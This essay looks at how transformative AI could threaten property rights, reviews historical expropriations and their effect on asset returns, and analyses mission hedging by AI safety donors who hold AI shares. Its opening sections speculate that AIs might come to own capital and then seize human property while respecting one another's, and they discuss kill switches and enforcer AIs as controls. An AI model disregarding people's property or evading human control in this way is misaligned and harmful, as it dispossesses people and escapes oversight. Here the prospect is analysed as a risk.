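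People could also lose their share of capital without any theft, if the law let AIs own property. Suppose AIs start with 1 percent of all capital, earn 30 percent a year and reinvest everything. People earn the same return but spend a third of it, so their capital grows 20 percent a year. The AIs would own half of all capital after about 57 years. Mowshowitz thinks the AIs might then stop respecting human property while still respecting one another's, which is how people have often treated rich groups with little power.

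### Reasons to expect enforcement

Trammell and Ho reply that developed countries already pay large sums to people whose work has little market value, especially the old. This shows that a state can support people it doesn't need as workers. But old people vote, and most of the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves, whereas robot owners would not expect to become poor.

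The owners would still have reason to protect one another. Today rich people keep paying taxes because the legal system, which their taxes help fund, would punish any of them who stopped. Trammell and Ho think such an arrangement could last, but they acknowledge that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end it.

Small owners would be the first to lose from such a bargain. Suppose they hold a fifth of all capital. Taking it would raise the large owners' wealth by 25 percent, but if capital grows 30 percent a year, they could gain about as much by waiting ten months, so it would hardly be worth risking their own holdings in a fight. If the large owners controlled all the armed robots, though, there might be no fight. Their main worry would then be that the strongest of them would rob the next weakest afterward.

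Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, applies similar reasoning to AIs. If there are many of them and none can win a revolution alone, even an AI that wants only to make paperclips might do better by trading under the existing rules. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host describes property rights in this argument as a stable way to coordinate. Assadi accepts that the argument fails if the benefits to AIs of switching to another system would outweigh the drawbacks. One such system might be one in which AIs respect only the property of those who can coordinate as well as they can.

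*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs would make that switch. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief, and AIs could likewise take human property and go on trusting one another. Assadi's argument is therefore much stronger if AIs are no better at coordinating with one another than with people.

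The dispute is different if AIs do what their developers want. Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) ridicules the idea that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. A commenter on the post, evidently the blogger Scott Alexander, defends it as one possible outcome. The commenter argues that AIs will obey national law if they follow their developers' written rules. The commenter adds that the executives and officials who could change those rules are mostly rich people with a stake in the present order, and would have little time to design a new one during the AI transition.

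Another commenter objects that whoever controlled the AIs would form a new ruling class and push shareholders aside. Alexander answers that no executive could seize control alone, and that the people whose help an executive would need would probably want to keep money. But in the scenario Alexander cites, even the richest tycoons rank below the few people who control the AIs. Shares would then keep their value only as long as those people allowed it.

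AI could also enforce property rights more reliably than courts do. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) suggests that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to stop settlers from seizing what belongs to others. The AI would prevent violations instead of punishing them later, and could enforce contracts if the parties wished.

A similar system on Earth would need overwhelming power over everyone it watched. Forethought warns that a bad set of rules might become permanent, and that one bug could affect every copy of the enforcer. It says no government should have such power today, and it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow code. Owners would be very safe if that code recognized their claims, but if it didn't, they could do nothing.

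### From a promise to a kill switch

If courts and governments might stop enforcing claims, owners have reason to want some power over the machines themselves. Trammell and Ho rank ways to share income from capital, from those that give no control to those that include the ability to shut a machine down.

| Scheme | What a citizen controls | How the citizen could lose the income |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from robot owners | Nothing | The owners stop giving |
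| Cash income from the state | A vote for the people who tax companies | The state stops paying, or companies escape its taxes |
| State investment fund | A vote for the people who manage the shares | The state keeps the dividends |
| Shares in the citizen's own name | Dividends and shareholder votes | The company or the courts ignore the title |
| Shares and a kill switch | A device that can stop or destroy particular machines | Someone disables the device |

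Shareholders keep their claim on a company that moves abroad, while a government may lose its ability to tax it. But a share is useful only if other people honor it, whereas someone with a kill switch can use it without anyone's cooperation, much as workers can withhold their labor by striking.

In 2022, Russian troops took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. The dealer lost the equipment but locked it remotely, so the thieves couldn't drive it. Small owners with kill switches in their machines could likewise deny large owners most of the gain from robbing them. But small owners could force others to share new wealth only if the economy depended on their machines. Many of them would also have to coordinate, as strikers do, because a single owner would have little influence.

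Physical possession doesn't guarantee control. The buyer of a robot may need the developer's software to run it, and then the developer has the kill switch. Kill switches on power plants would also be dangerous, since a hacker or an angry owner could cut off everyone else's electricity. Trammell and Ho acknowledge these risks and use kill switches mainly to show what direct control would mean.

Citizens could use a cash income to buy shares, or a family farm they could control directly. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state might buy capital for them instead. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. A small owner also can't easily persuade a company to install a kill switch. And if widespread control of machines makes it harder for anyone to seize power, each owner's control also protects their neighbors, so individuals would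 buy too little of it.

### How often owners have lost everything

States have stopped enforcing property rights many times for reasons unrelated to AI. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, compared share prices in 39 countries between 1921 and 1996. US shares rose 4.3 percent a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the other countries was 0.8 percent. Over 75 years, excluding dividends, an investment would grow to about 24 times its original value at the US rate and about 1.8 times at the median rate. An investor who studies only the US record will therefore underestimate the danger from war and expropriation.

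Even these figures may be too favorable. In *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, Białkowski and Ronn (2014) criticize Jorion and Goetzmann for assuming that shareholders lost 75 percent when a market closed for good. They argue that the loss was total in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949. They also count Germany in 1933 and France in 1940 as total losses, because an owner without civil rights can't rely on having any purchasing power.

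That overstates the average loss, since many German shareholders kept their shares throughout. But the losses were uneven. The Nazi state robbed Jewish owners of nearly everything while other Germans went on trading shares in the same companies. Some fear that AIs would be similarly selective, respecting one another's property but stealing people's.

### Russia and China

Russia had about 6 percent of the world's stock market value in 1900, according to CFA Institute Research Foundation's *Financial Market History* (2016). *The Russian Stock Market Before the Revolution* (Taylor, 2018) finds that Russian shares returned about as much as American ones in the half-century before 1914. Investors could not have predicted from those returns that they would lose their shares after the 1917 revolution.

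The Bolsheviks abolished landlords' ownership of land without compensation the day after they took power in November 1917. Within three months they had nationalized the banks, confiscated gold from safe-deposit boxes, stopped dividends and share trading, and repudiated the state's debts. Inflation destroyed the value of cash, and the new ruble the government introduced in 1924 was worth 50 billion old ones.

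Some claims lasted a little longer. Peasants kept the land they had taken from landlords until the state began forcing them into collective farms in 1929. Foreign bondholders demanded payment for decades, and in 1996 Russia agreed to settle with France for $400 million, a tiny fraction of what French savers had lost.

In China, owners lost much of their wealth before the Communists won. In August 1948 the Nationalist government ordered people to exchange gold, silver and foreign money for a new currency, which lost nearly all its value by the following spring. People who obeyed lost their savings, while those who smuggled gold to Hong Kong could start again.

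Communist forces occupied Shanghai in May 1949, and the city did not have a stock exchange again until December 1990. The new government took landlords' fields without payment, gave them to peasants, and within a few years moved the peasants into collectives. By most estimates, hundreds of thousands of landlords died. Some factory owners did better at first. When the state took over their businesses in 1956, it promised them 5 percent a year on the assessed value, but stopped paying in 1966.

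### Germany after each world war

Germany's wartime and postwar governments printed money until, in November 1923, a trillion paper marks were worth one mark of 1914. Germans had bought about 98 billion marks of war bonds, which at that rate were together worth about a tenth of one prewar mark. A 1925 law restored a quarter of the original value of mortgages, but much less of the value of most government bonds.

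German share prices rose by 305 billion percent in 1923, according to *Triumph of the Optimists* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2002), but shareholders had suffered badly earlier in the inflation. Costantino Bresciani-Turroni calculated that in late 1922 all the shares of the carmaker Daimler were together worth as much as 327 of its cars. Daimler still had its factories when the inflation ended, so its shareholders still owned something. Landowners kept their land and could pay off mortgages with worthless money. City landlords gained less than they might have, because the government held down rents and later taxed buildings heavily.

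After the Second World War, what German owners kept depended on which army occupied their area. In the Soviet zone, the authorities took every estate larger than 100 hectares without compensation. In the western zones, landowners kept their titles, and the Allies replaced the currency in June 1948. Apart from a small allowance for each person, savers eventually received 6.50 new marks for every 100 old ones. Most private debts fell by 90 percent, and holders of Reich bonds initially got nothing.

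German shares lost 91 percent of their real value between 1945 and 1948, then gained 156 percent in 1949. An owner who held shares through 1948 and 1949 ended those two years with 27 percent of the starting value. West Germany also imposed a 50 percent levy on the net wealth people still had in 1948, to compensate those who had lost homes and savings. Owners could pay over about 30 years, so most could pay from income without selling property.

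### Japan's defeat and land reform

Japanese shares did even worse, losing 97 percent of their real value between 1944 and 1947. The government froze bank deposits in February 1946 and let a household head withdraw only 300 yen a month, while inflation eroded the value of the rest. Wholesale prices rose about sixtyfold between 1945 and 1949, so someone who held cash or government bonds throughout lost over 98 percent of their real value. A one-time tax took between 25 and 90 percent of larger fortunes.

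Japan also passed a land reform in 1946, under pressure from the American occupiers. The state bought all farmland owned by absentee landlords, and most leased land above about one hectare from landlords who lived nearby, then sold it to the tenants. It paid the landlords in bonds at prices based on 1945 values. By 1949, such a payment bought less than 2 percent of what it would have bought in 1945. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth.

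The same reform turned many tenants into owners, and those near cities later became rich as land prices rose. Farmers who already worked their own small plots could generally keep them. Land in postwar Japan was therefore an excellent asset for people who farmed it but one of the worst for landlords.

### The US gold order of 1933

The US has also forced people to give up an asset, without having lost a war or had a revolution. On April 5, 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered people to hand in gold coins, bullion and certificates by May 1, with exceptions such as rare coins and up to $100 in gold coin per person. Violators faced up to ten years in prison. The government paid $20.67 an ounce, then raised the official price to $35 in January 1934, so people who had obeyed missed a 69 percent gain.

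Their loss was modest compared with losses in Berlin or Shanghai. Consumer prices had fallen by about a quarter since 1929, so the dollars they received bought more than their gold would have bought before the Depression. They could also put the money into US shares, which returned 57 percent after inflation in 1933, though this followed an enormous crash.

The US government took gold, which people had bought as insurance against governments, while still respecting most other property. Americans could not freely own gold again until the end of 1974. Many bonds had promised payment in gold to protect lenders from a devaluation of the dollar, but Congress canceled those promises in June 1933, and the Supreme Court left lenders without compensation by five votes to four.

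### Which holdings survived

| Event | Shares | Government bonds | Cash and deposits | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia from 1917 | Total loss | Total loss at home | Nearly total loss | Landlords lost everything, peasants gained until 1929 |
| Germany, 1914–1923 | Large loss, but owners kept the companies | Nearly total loss | Nearly total loss | Owners kept it, and inflation erased their debts |
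| West Germany, 1945–1949 | 91% loss by 1948, then a partial recovery | Nearly total loss | Over 90% loss for most savings | Owners kept it but later paid a levy |
| Japan, 1944–1950 | 97% loss by 1947, then a recovery | Over 98% loss | Over 98% loss | Farm landlords lost nearly everything, tenants gained |
| China from 1949 | Total loss, with small payments to some owners until 1966 | Total loss | Nearly total loss | Landlords lost everything, peasants gained for a few years |
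| US, 1933 | 57% gain that year | Paid in dollars worth less gold | Kept most of its purchasing power | No seizure |

Shares did much better than bonds or cash wherever the winners restored a market economy, because the companies survived while bonds and cash lost much of their value. Between 1900 and 2000, Japanese shares returned 4.5 percent a year after inflation and Japanese bonds lost 1.6 percent a year, according to Dimson and colleagues. Over the century, one yen in shares grew about 85-fold in purchasing power, while one yen in bonds shrank to about a fifth. Shareholders had to avoid selling during the collapse to get that return, which was hard for anyone who needed the money for food.

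Under Communist governments, it made almost no difference whether people held shares or bonds. Among landowners, those who worked the land themselves did best and absentee landlords did worst. Gold kept its value for people who hid it or took it abroad, but stock market indexes don't show how many managed to do so.

Mixing shares and bonds within one country gave little protection. In their 2026 yearbook, Dimson and colleagues report that shares and bonds have each lost more than 70 percent in real terms several times, while a mix of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds has never fallen by more than half. But the mix must have fallen by more than half inside Japan in the 1940s, when both shares and bonds lost over 90 percent within a few years. Owning assets in several countries would have helped more, if the investor could still reach them.

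### How far the comparison goes

Shares in West Germany and Japan recovered partly because skilled workers had survived and could run the bombed factories, making them valuable again. The US also wanted both countries as allies against the Soviet Union, so it had reason to restore their economies and win over their people. Land reform in Japan was partly an attempt to keep poor farmers from supporting communism.

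A government with robot workers and soldiers would have none of these reasons to restore broad ownership. If it stopped enforcing shareholders' rights, it might never have to start again. The companies could recover within months while their former owners got nothing. The experience of West German and Japanese shareholders who held on through the collapse is therefore a poor guide to what would follow a similar loss of property rights under transformative AI.

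But some past motives for taking property would weaken too. The Bolsheviks and the Chinese Communists took land from a few landlords to win the support of many peasants, whom they needed as fighters. A ruler with robot soldiers would not need to win such support. Rapid growth would also make old holdings small compared with new wealth, so a ruler might find it easier to leave them alone than to seize them. Owners would then depend on the ruler's indifference, and modest holdings could be safer than those large enough to be a source of power.

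Hiding property or fleeing with it would be much harder if AI could search every financial record and watch every border. The Russian government missed some gold because it didn't know where to look, and Chinese families crossed into Hong Kong past human guards. With such AI, gold and other portable assets might protect their owners less than they did in the twentieth century.

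## Mission hedging: investing for the worlds where money matters most

Most asset owners want to know how much wealth a boom or a collapse would leave them. A foundation also has to ask how much good each dollar would do in either case. For example, AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing catastrophes, may need a great deal of money soon if transformative AI is five years away, but there is time to raise more if it is fifty years away.

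Mission hedging means holding assets that pay most in the worlds where the holder's cause most needs money. A foundation that worries about AI companies might therefore buy their shares. It would accept a lower average return if the money came when it was most needed.

### From tobacco shares to AI shares

*Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) named the strategy and modeled it formally. Campaigners were then urging endowments to sell their fossil-fuel shares. Roth Tran, an economist at the Federal Reserve, argued that a foundation fighting an industry could do better by owning more of it.

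*Mission insurance* (2019), an American Economic Association article based on an interview with Roth Tran, gives the example of an anti-smoking foundation that owns tobacco shares. If a tobacco company gets advertising laws weakened, its shares rise, and the foundation has more money to fight back. If the company goes out of business, the foundation loses money it no longer needs.

In the model, a foundation invests its endowment, and then a shock changes both the returns on its assets and the amount of harm in the world. The foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. Let $V$ be the good that an extra dollar does after the shock. Moving a little money from asset $k$ to asset $j$ then changes the expected good by

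$$E[V]\,E[r_j - r_k] + (\beta_j - \beta_k)\,\mathrm{Cov}(V, r_m) + \mathrm{Cov}(V, \varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_k)$$

The first term is the difference in average returns. In the second, $r_m$ is the return on the whole market and $\beta$ measures how strongly an asset moves with it. A charity that trains unemployed people would want a low $\beta$, because it needs money most in a slump, while one that protects open land from builders might want a high $\beta$. In the third term, $\varepsilon$ is the part of an asset's return unrelated to the market, such as a tobacco company's gain when more people smoke. Ordinary investors diversify to get rid of this part, but the anti-smoking foundation wants it.

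The strategy works only if a dollar does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two reasons this might be true. The damage may grow faster than the harmful activity, as when developers destroy the last piece of a species' habitat. Or the benefit of a remedy may grow in proportion to the problem. An advertising campaign that persuades 1 percent of smokers to quit helps twice as many people if there are twice as many smokers.

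In 2018, Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to other causes, including AI, under the slogan of investing in "evil" to do more good. Hillebrandt gives a fossil-fuel example with invented figures, in which a climate foundation has $1 million and the world is equally likely to warm by one degree or by four.

| | One degree of warming | Four degrees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
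| Profit from a diversified fund | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Years of healthy life saved per $1,000 | 10 | 100 | |
| Years saved with oil shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |
| Years saved with the diversified fund | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The oil shares earn 30 percent less on average but save 11 percent more years of healthy life. The example assumes that oil companies profit when the world burns more oil. But if a war cut off supplies, their shares could rise because the world had less oil to burn. Hillebrandt also points out that the value of climate spending might rise with warming and then fall once it was too late to do much.

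### Two other reasons to buy AI shares

Donors may also buy AI shares simply for profit, because they think the market underestimates AI. This motive would make sense even if a dollar did equal good in every world, but it disappears once the shares are fairly priced, whereas a mission hedger can still have reason to buy them at that price.

People who fear losing their wages to AI may buy AI shares to insure their own spending, but a foundation has no wages to lose. An AI safety researcher who also donates could have all three motives. Each supports a different amount of AI shares, and adding those amounts together without noticing can lead to a very concentrated portfolio.

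### A worked example

Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of advancing fast over the next few years. A dollar in an AI fund becomes $3 if it does and 62.5 cents if it doesn't. A dollar in an index fund becomes $1.10 either way. Both funds average $1.10 per dollar invested, since 0.2 × $3 + 0.8 × $0.625 = $1.10.

Now let a dollar do one unit of good if AI is slow and five units if it is fast. The AI fund produces

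$$0.2 \times 3 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0.625 \times 1 = 3.5$$

units of good on average, and the index fund produces 1.98. If a dollar instead does only half as much good in the fast world, the AI fund produces 0.80 units and the index fund 0.99.

| Good done by a dollar if AI is fast (slow = 1) | AI fund | Index fund |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.50 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Under the first row's assumptions, the foundation could pay 43 percent of the AI fund's final value in fees and still do as much good as it would with the index fund. Under the last row's assumptions, it should avoid the AI fund even if the fees are zero.

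It isn't clear which row is closest to the truth. Fast progress leaves less time for someone else to make the same discovery, so a researcher the foundation funds today makes more difference. But a dollar could do less good in a fast world if governments and other donors were already spending heavily, if the foundation couldn't find enough skilled people, or if the important decisions had already been made.

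Even a foundation that thinks the market underestimates the chance of fast AI may do more good with the index fund. Suppose the foundation puts that chance at 30 percent, while market prices imply 20 percent. The AI fund then has an expected result of $1.34 per dollar invested, compared with $1.10 for the index fund. But if a dollar does half as much good in the fast world, the AI fund's expected good is slightly lower, at 0.89 units against 0.94.

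### When extra spending does less good

The example assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first. In practice a foundation funds its best projects first, so its later dollars do less good. The parameter $\gamma$ from the Ramsey rule can also describe this decline. After spending doubles, the next dollar does half as much good if $\gamma$ is 1 and a quarter as much if it is 2.

Let $m$ be the good done by a dollar in the fast world relative to the slow one, at the same level of spending. When the two funds have equal average returns, the best plan makes

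$$\frac{\text{spending if AI is fast}}{\text{spending if AI is slow}} = m^{1/\gamma}$$

If $m$ is 5, the foundation should aim to spend five times as much in the fast world when $\gamma$ is 1, but only about 2.2 times as much when $\gamma$ is 2. The AI fund alone gives a ratio of 4.8. These are the best fractions to put in it, assuming the foundation doesn't borrow or bet against AI:

| Good done by a dollar if AI is fast | Best fraction in AI fund, $\gamma$ = 1 | Best fraction in AI fund, $\gamma$ = 2 |
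|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 46% |
| 2 | 39% | 18% |
| 1 or less | 0% | 0% |

Diminishing returns therefore reduce the best amount of hedging but don't eliminate it. The spending in this formula is everyone's spending on the cause. A small foundation has little effect on the total, so it needs to know what other donors own.

### Dickens's test

In 2022 Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for donors, tried to put real numbers into such a model. Dickens imagined a donor who sells a few shares in one company. The donor can invest the proceeds in a basket of AI shares or a widely diversified portfolio, and can borrow to invest more in either. The better choice depends mainly on three inputs.

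The case for mission hedging depends partly on how the value of money changes with AI progress. Dickens mostly assumed that it rises in proportion, so that twice as much progress makes an extra dollar twice as useful. The reasoning is that research is like drawing ideas from an urn. If fast AI progress leaves time for only a few draws, each one matters more because nobody else is likely to draw the same idea later. Dickens admitted having no strong justification for this assumption.

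Dickens also tried a version in which wealth grows until transformative AI arrives, and the result then depends on how much money the donor has. In this version, no reasonable inputs made the AI basket the better choice.

The model also needs the volatility of AI progress, meaning how far progress tends to stray from its usual pace. If progress were perfectly steady, there would be nothing to hedge. Dickens used three stand-ins:

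| Stand-in for AI progress | Period | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of 66 US industries | 1973–2013 | 18% to 20% |
| AI scores on benchmark tests | 1985–2019 | 15% |
| Changes in forecasts of when general AI will arrive | Up to April 2022 | About 4% |

The forecasts are the most relevant evidence, but there were very few of them, and the plentiful industry data have little to do with AI.

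The last input is how closely an asset follows AI progress. Dickens measured this by correlation, which is 1 if two things always move together and 0 if they are unrelated. Across industries, the correlation between share returns and revenue growth averaged 0.21. Subtracting the movement of the whole market lowered it to 0.04.

Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with benchmark progress from 2008 to 2021, barely more than the S&P 500's 0.15. Their correlation with growth in the size of AI models was higher, at 0.33 to 0.52, but on one of the two measures the S&P 500's was almost as high. Dickens guessed that a correlation of 0.5 was about the best any hedge could achieve.

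The AI basket usually lost. Against a leveraged portfolio of global shares and bonds, leveraged meaning partly bought with borrowed money, it needed the following:

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which the AI basket won |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 or more |
| 15% | 0.3 or more |
| 10% | 0.5 or more |
| Below 10% | No plausible value |

Dickens also tested a portfolio that favored cheap shares and shares with rising prices, and expected it to earn 9 percent a year. The AI basket did worse than that portfolio even under optimistic assumptions.

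Borrowing explains much of the result. Dickens assumed that the global portfolio returns 5 percent a year with 9 percent volatility, that AI shares return 7 percent with 25 percent volatility, and that borrowing costs 2 percent. A donor willing to accept 30 percent volatility could then borrow $2.33 for each dollar of their own and earn about 12 percent from the global portfolio. AI shares are so volatile that the same donor could borrow only 20 cents per dollar, for a return of 8 percent. In a typical fast-AI world, AI shares don't gain enough to make up the difference.

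Dickens compares mission hedging with a bakery's hedge against the price of wheat. If the bakery keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit and wheat is its only cost, a small rise in the price of wheat can wipe out half the profit. A wheat contract tracks that price perfectly. By contrast, a small acceleration in AI raises the value of a donated dollar only a little, and no share tracks AI nearly as well.

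But Dickens thinks donors who can't borrow should probably do some mission hedging, because they can't turn the safer portfolio into a high-return one. Borrowing enough to do that is also dangerous. A foundation that held US shares and borrowed enough to reach a volatility of 30 percent would have lost 96 percent of its investment between 1929 and 1932.

Dickens was 70 percent confident that AI safety donors should not increase their mission hedging, a fairly weak conclusion that applied only to hedging. If AI shares beat the market by one percentage point a year, they would be a better investment than the global portfolio even with a correlation of 0.2 and a volatility of 10 percent.

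### What data from 2025 and 2026 would change

Borrowing now costs much more than 2 percent, since even the US government pays 4.85 percent to borrow for ten years. If a donor paid 5 percent and expected returns had not changed, borrowing would not raise the global portfolio's 5 percent return, and the AI basket would return about 7.4 percent. But bonds now pay more too. If every expected return had risen by 3 percentage points, as the cost of borrowing has, the leveraged global portfolio would again be 4 points ahead.

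Investors can also buy shares in companies that are more focused on AI. In 2022 AI was a small part of Google's business, so Google's shares tracked AI progress only weakly. Anthropic sells almost nothing but AI, and AI chips produce most of Nvidia's revenue. Their shares' correlation with AI progress is probably higher than in Dickens's data, but Anthropic has traded for only about two weeks, which is far too short to measure it.

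Even a pure AI company can fail to profit from an AI boom. In the competitive AI scenario, progress is fast but developers earn little, so a safety foundation would need money just as its AI shares did badly. Chipmakers might do better for a while. In the state-controlled scenario, a government could take the gains from both. Suppose the AI fund in the worked example triples in only half of the fast worlds and falls to 62.5 cents on the dollar in every other world, for an average loss of 14 percent. If a dollar does five times as much good in all the fast worlds, the fund still produces an average of 2.31 units of good per dollar invested, compared with 1.98 for the index fund, so an imperfect hedge can be worth having if the need for money varies enough between worlds.

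It is less clear what recent data imply about volatility. Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast, but growth that everyone expects is not volatility, and a hedge pays out on surprises. A longer series of the forecasts that Andrews and Farboodi compared with bond yields would be a better guide to volatility than the revenue of 66 industries before 2013.

The largest change is that much of the relevant donors' money is now in Anthropic. Dickens assumed that almost nobody was hedging against AI and that half of this money was in a few large holdings only weakly linked to AI progress.

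### Funding that rises and falls with share prices

AI shares could leave charities with plenty of money one year and none the next. In *most donors get risk wrong*, Lewars (2026) advises donors with AI wealth to diversify. Semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in July, and shares in a single company are riskier still. Lewars cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 US shares since 1926, which found that most returned less than Treasury bills over their lifetimes.

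Lewars argues that if AI shares crash, most of the funding for effective charities will fall at once, and a donated dollar will do the most good then. The mission hedger assumes it will do the least good then. Both can be right, but about different charities. Malaria kills as many children after a crash as before it, so a malaria charity would badly need the missing money. An AI safety charity might need less money if the shares fell because AI had stalled, but not if they fell because of higher interest rates or a price war.

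A foundation can reduce the problem by keeping enough money for two or three years of planned grants in safe short-term assets and hedging only with the rest. It would give up some of its gain in a boom, but it wouldn't have to cancel grants after a bad year. According to Lewars, making a grant and being unable to continue it is often worse than not making it.

### Gains that arrive too late

A hedge is useless if the foundation can't spend the gains before the important decisions are made. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Owners of shares in private companies may have to wait much longer. Once the shares are sold, someone has to find projects to fund, and the projects have to hire people. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy,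 told Pollard that putting charitable money to use is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

The worked example can include this delay. Suppose that if AI is fast, the foundation spends only a fraction $q$ of its money in time and the rest does no good. The AI fund then produces $3q + 0.5$ units of good and the index fund $1.1q + 0.88$, so the AI fund is better only if $q$ is above 20 percent.

The foundation could also spend the dollar today. If that does five units of good in the fast world and one in the slow world, the average is 1.8 units. Investing in the AI fund and waiting does more good only if the foundation can spend at least 43 percent of its money in time. A donor who expects AI to arrive suddenly should therefore give more now, even if AI shares would be an excellent investment.

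Donors disagree about how much to save. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* disputes the philosopher Will MacAskill's case for saving money until AI begins to improve itself very quickly. A comment on it quotes Mowshowitz's view that donors who expect this soon should spend as fast as they can to make it go well. The discussion also includes uses for large sums today, such as helping to elect wise US leaders before AI takes off.

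The best reason to wait is that AI might remove the shortage of researchers. A foundation could rent computing power and have thousands of AI systems work on safety, with far fewer new staff. But developers would want the same computing power for their own research, and in a boom they could outbid any foundation. The saved money would be more useful if the foundation had reserved computing power in advance.

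### Worlds that end in extinction

A safety donor wants money before a catastrophe, when spending it might prevent one. Because shares pay nothing if AI kills everyone, the hedge depends on AI shares rising well before the danger becomes acute and on the donor selling in time.

If half of the fast worlds end so suddenly that nobody can spend the gains, a dollar in a fast world does an average of 2.5 units of good instead of five. The AI fund then produces 2.0 units of good and the index fund 1.43, so hedging is still better. The index fund would do more good if more than four-fifths of the fast worlds ended that way. Investors might also see the danger coming and sell, and the AI fund's shares could then fall just when the foundation needed to spend.

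### Whether buying the shares helps the companies

An investor who buys existing shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, not the company. The purchase could still help the company by raising the share price, which makes it cheaper to sell new shares or pay staff with them. Roth Tran reviews the evidence and finds these effects are usually small. Joining the S&P 500, which forces many funds to buy, has raised a share's price by up to 3 percent. In one model of pollution, the departure of environmentally minded investors makes a firm adopt cleaner technology only if they made up at least 20 percent of its investors.

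A foundation that puts $100 million into Anthropic at a $2.2 trillion valuation buys less than 0.005 percent of it. The objection is much stronger against investing in a young private company or buying newly issued shares, because that money goes to the company and pays for its research. Some early investors in Anthropic, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, also fund AI safety. They helped build the company whose success they now need to guard against, though other investors might have supplied the money instead.

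Some donors will object to profiting from dangerous work regardless of whether their investment affects the company. Roth Tran's model includes this distaste as a disadvantage of such investments, along with the risk of losing other donors. Most US foundations needn't worry about losing donors, since 64 percent of them received no donations in 2011. The risk is greater for charities that depend on public trust.

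### Conflicts of interest

A donor who owns AI shares loses money if governments slow AI down. That could make the donor less willing to fund campaigns for strict regulation or a pause, even if those campaigns would do the most good. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, but they still have a reason to want the stake to gain value, because they would then have more to give away.

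The problem also affects the charities. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviews of companies' safety claims, and that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Several other safety groups have published no policy on gifts from AI company employees.

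*ea as a moloch nobody chose* argues that donors with the same employer, friends, advisers and shares will tend to fund similar things even if they don't coordinate. It acknowledges that some employees may still support critics of their industry, as some drug company employees do, and that governments and older foundations are beginning to fund AI safety too. A donor who wants to hedge could reduce the conflict by letting someone without AI shares choose the grants. Owning a broad mix of AI and chip shares would also leave the donor less attached to any one company, but a pause would still hurt most of those companies.

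### How much AI safety donors already own

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. At the February valuation of $380 billion, the pledge was worth about $37.8 billion, according to Transformer. It was worth $112 billion at the November offering price, according to Pollard, and about $163 billion at the December 3 share price. If the shares fell by half from that price, the expected gifts would shrink by more than $80 billion.

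The Public Benefit Fund's 847 million Anthropic shares were worth another $103 billion on December 3. Many Anthropic employees have promised gifts too, and the company matches them with more of its shares. The OpenAI Foundation's fortune also depends on AI, through its stake in OpenAI.

Much of this money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, and the founders' pledge isn't legally binding. But AI safety is a small field, and donors probably spend less than $2 billion a year on its nonprofits. If a tenth of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, that would be about $16 billion, enough for at least eight years of spending at that rate.

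Suppose a small foundation has no AI shares, while the other donors to its cause have put everything into the AI fund from the worked example and so will spend 4.8 times as much if AI is fast. At equal spending, a dollar would do five times as much good in the fast world, but the other donors' extra spending reduces that advantage. With $\gamma$ = 1, the foundation's dollar does almost the same good in both worlds, so the two funds are about equally useful. With $\gamma$ = 2, it does only about a fifth as much good in the fast world, and the index fund is more useful, at 0.93 units compared with 0.63 for the AI fund.

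Other donors therefore have a strong reason not to add to existing donors' exposure, and Anthropic's owners have a strong reason to sell some of their shares when they can. The case for selling Anthropic shares is stronger than the case for selling AI shares in general, because if another developer wins the race, AI safety will still need money but donors who own only Anthropic may have much less of it. Replacing some of their Anthropic shares with an index fund and shares in chipmakers and other developers would keep part of the hedge while protecting against that outcome.

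A donor could still reasonably buy more AI shares if their cause would need far more money in a boom and few existing owners of those shares were likely to fund it. Campaigns to pause AI may be an example, because people whose wealth depends on AI companies have a reason not to support a pause. This would only work if the campaigns could use the money quickly and their donors were willing to spend it on stopping the companies that had made them rich.
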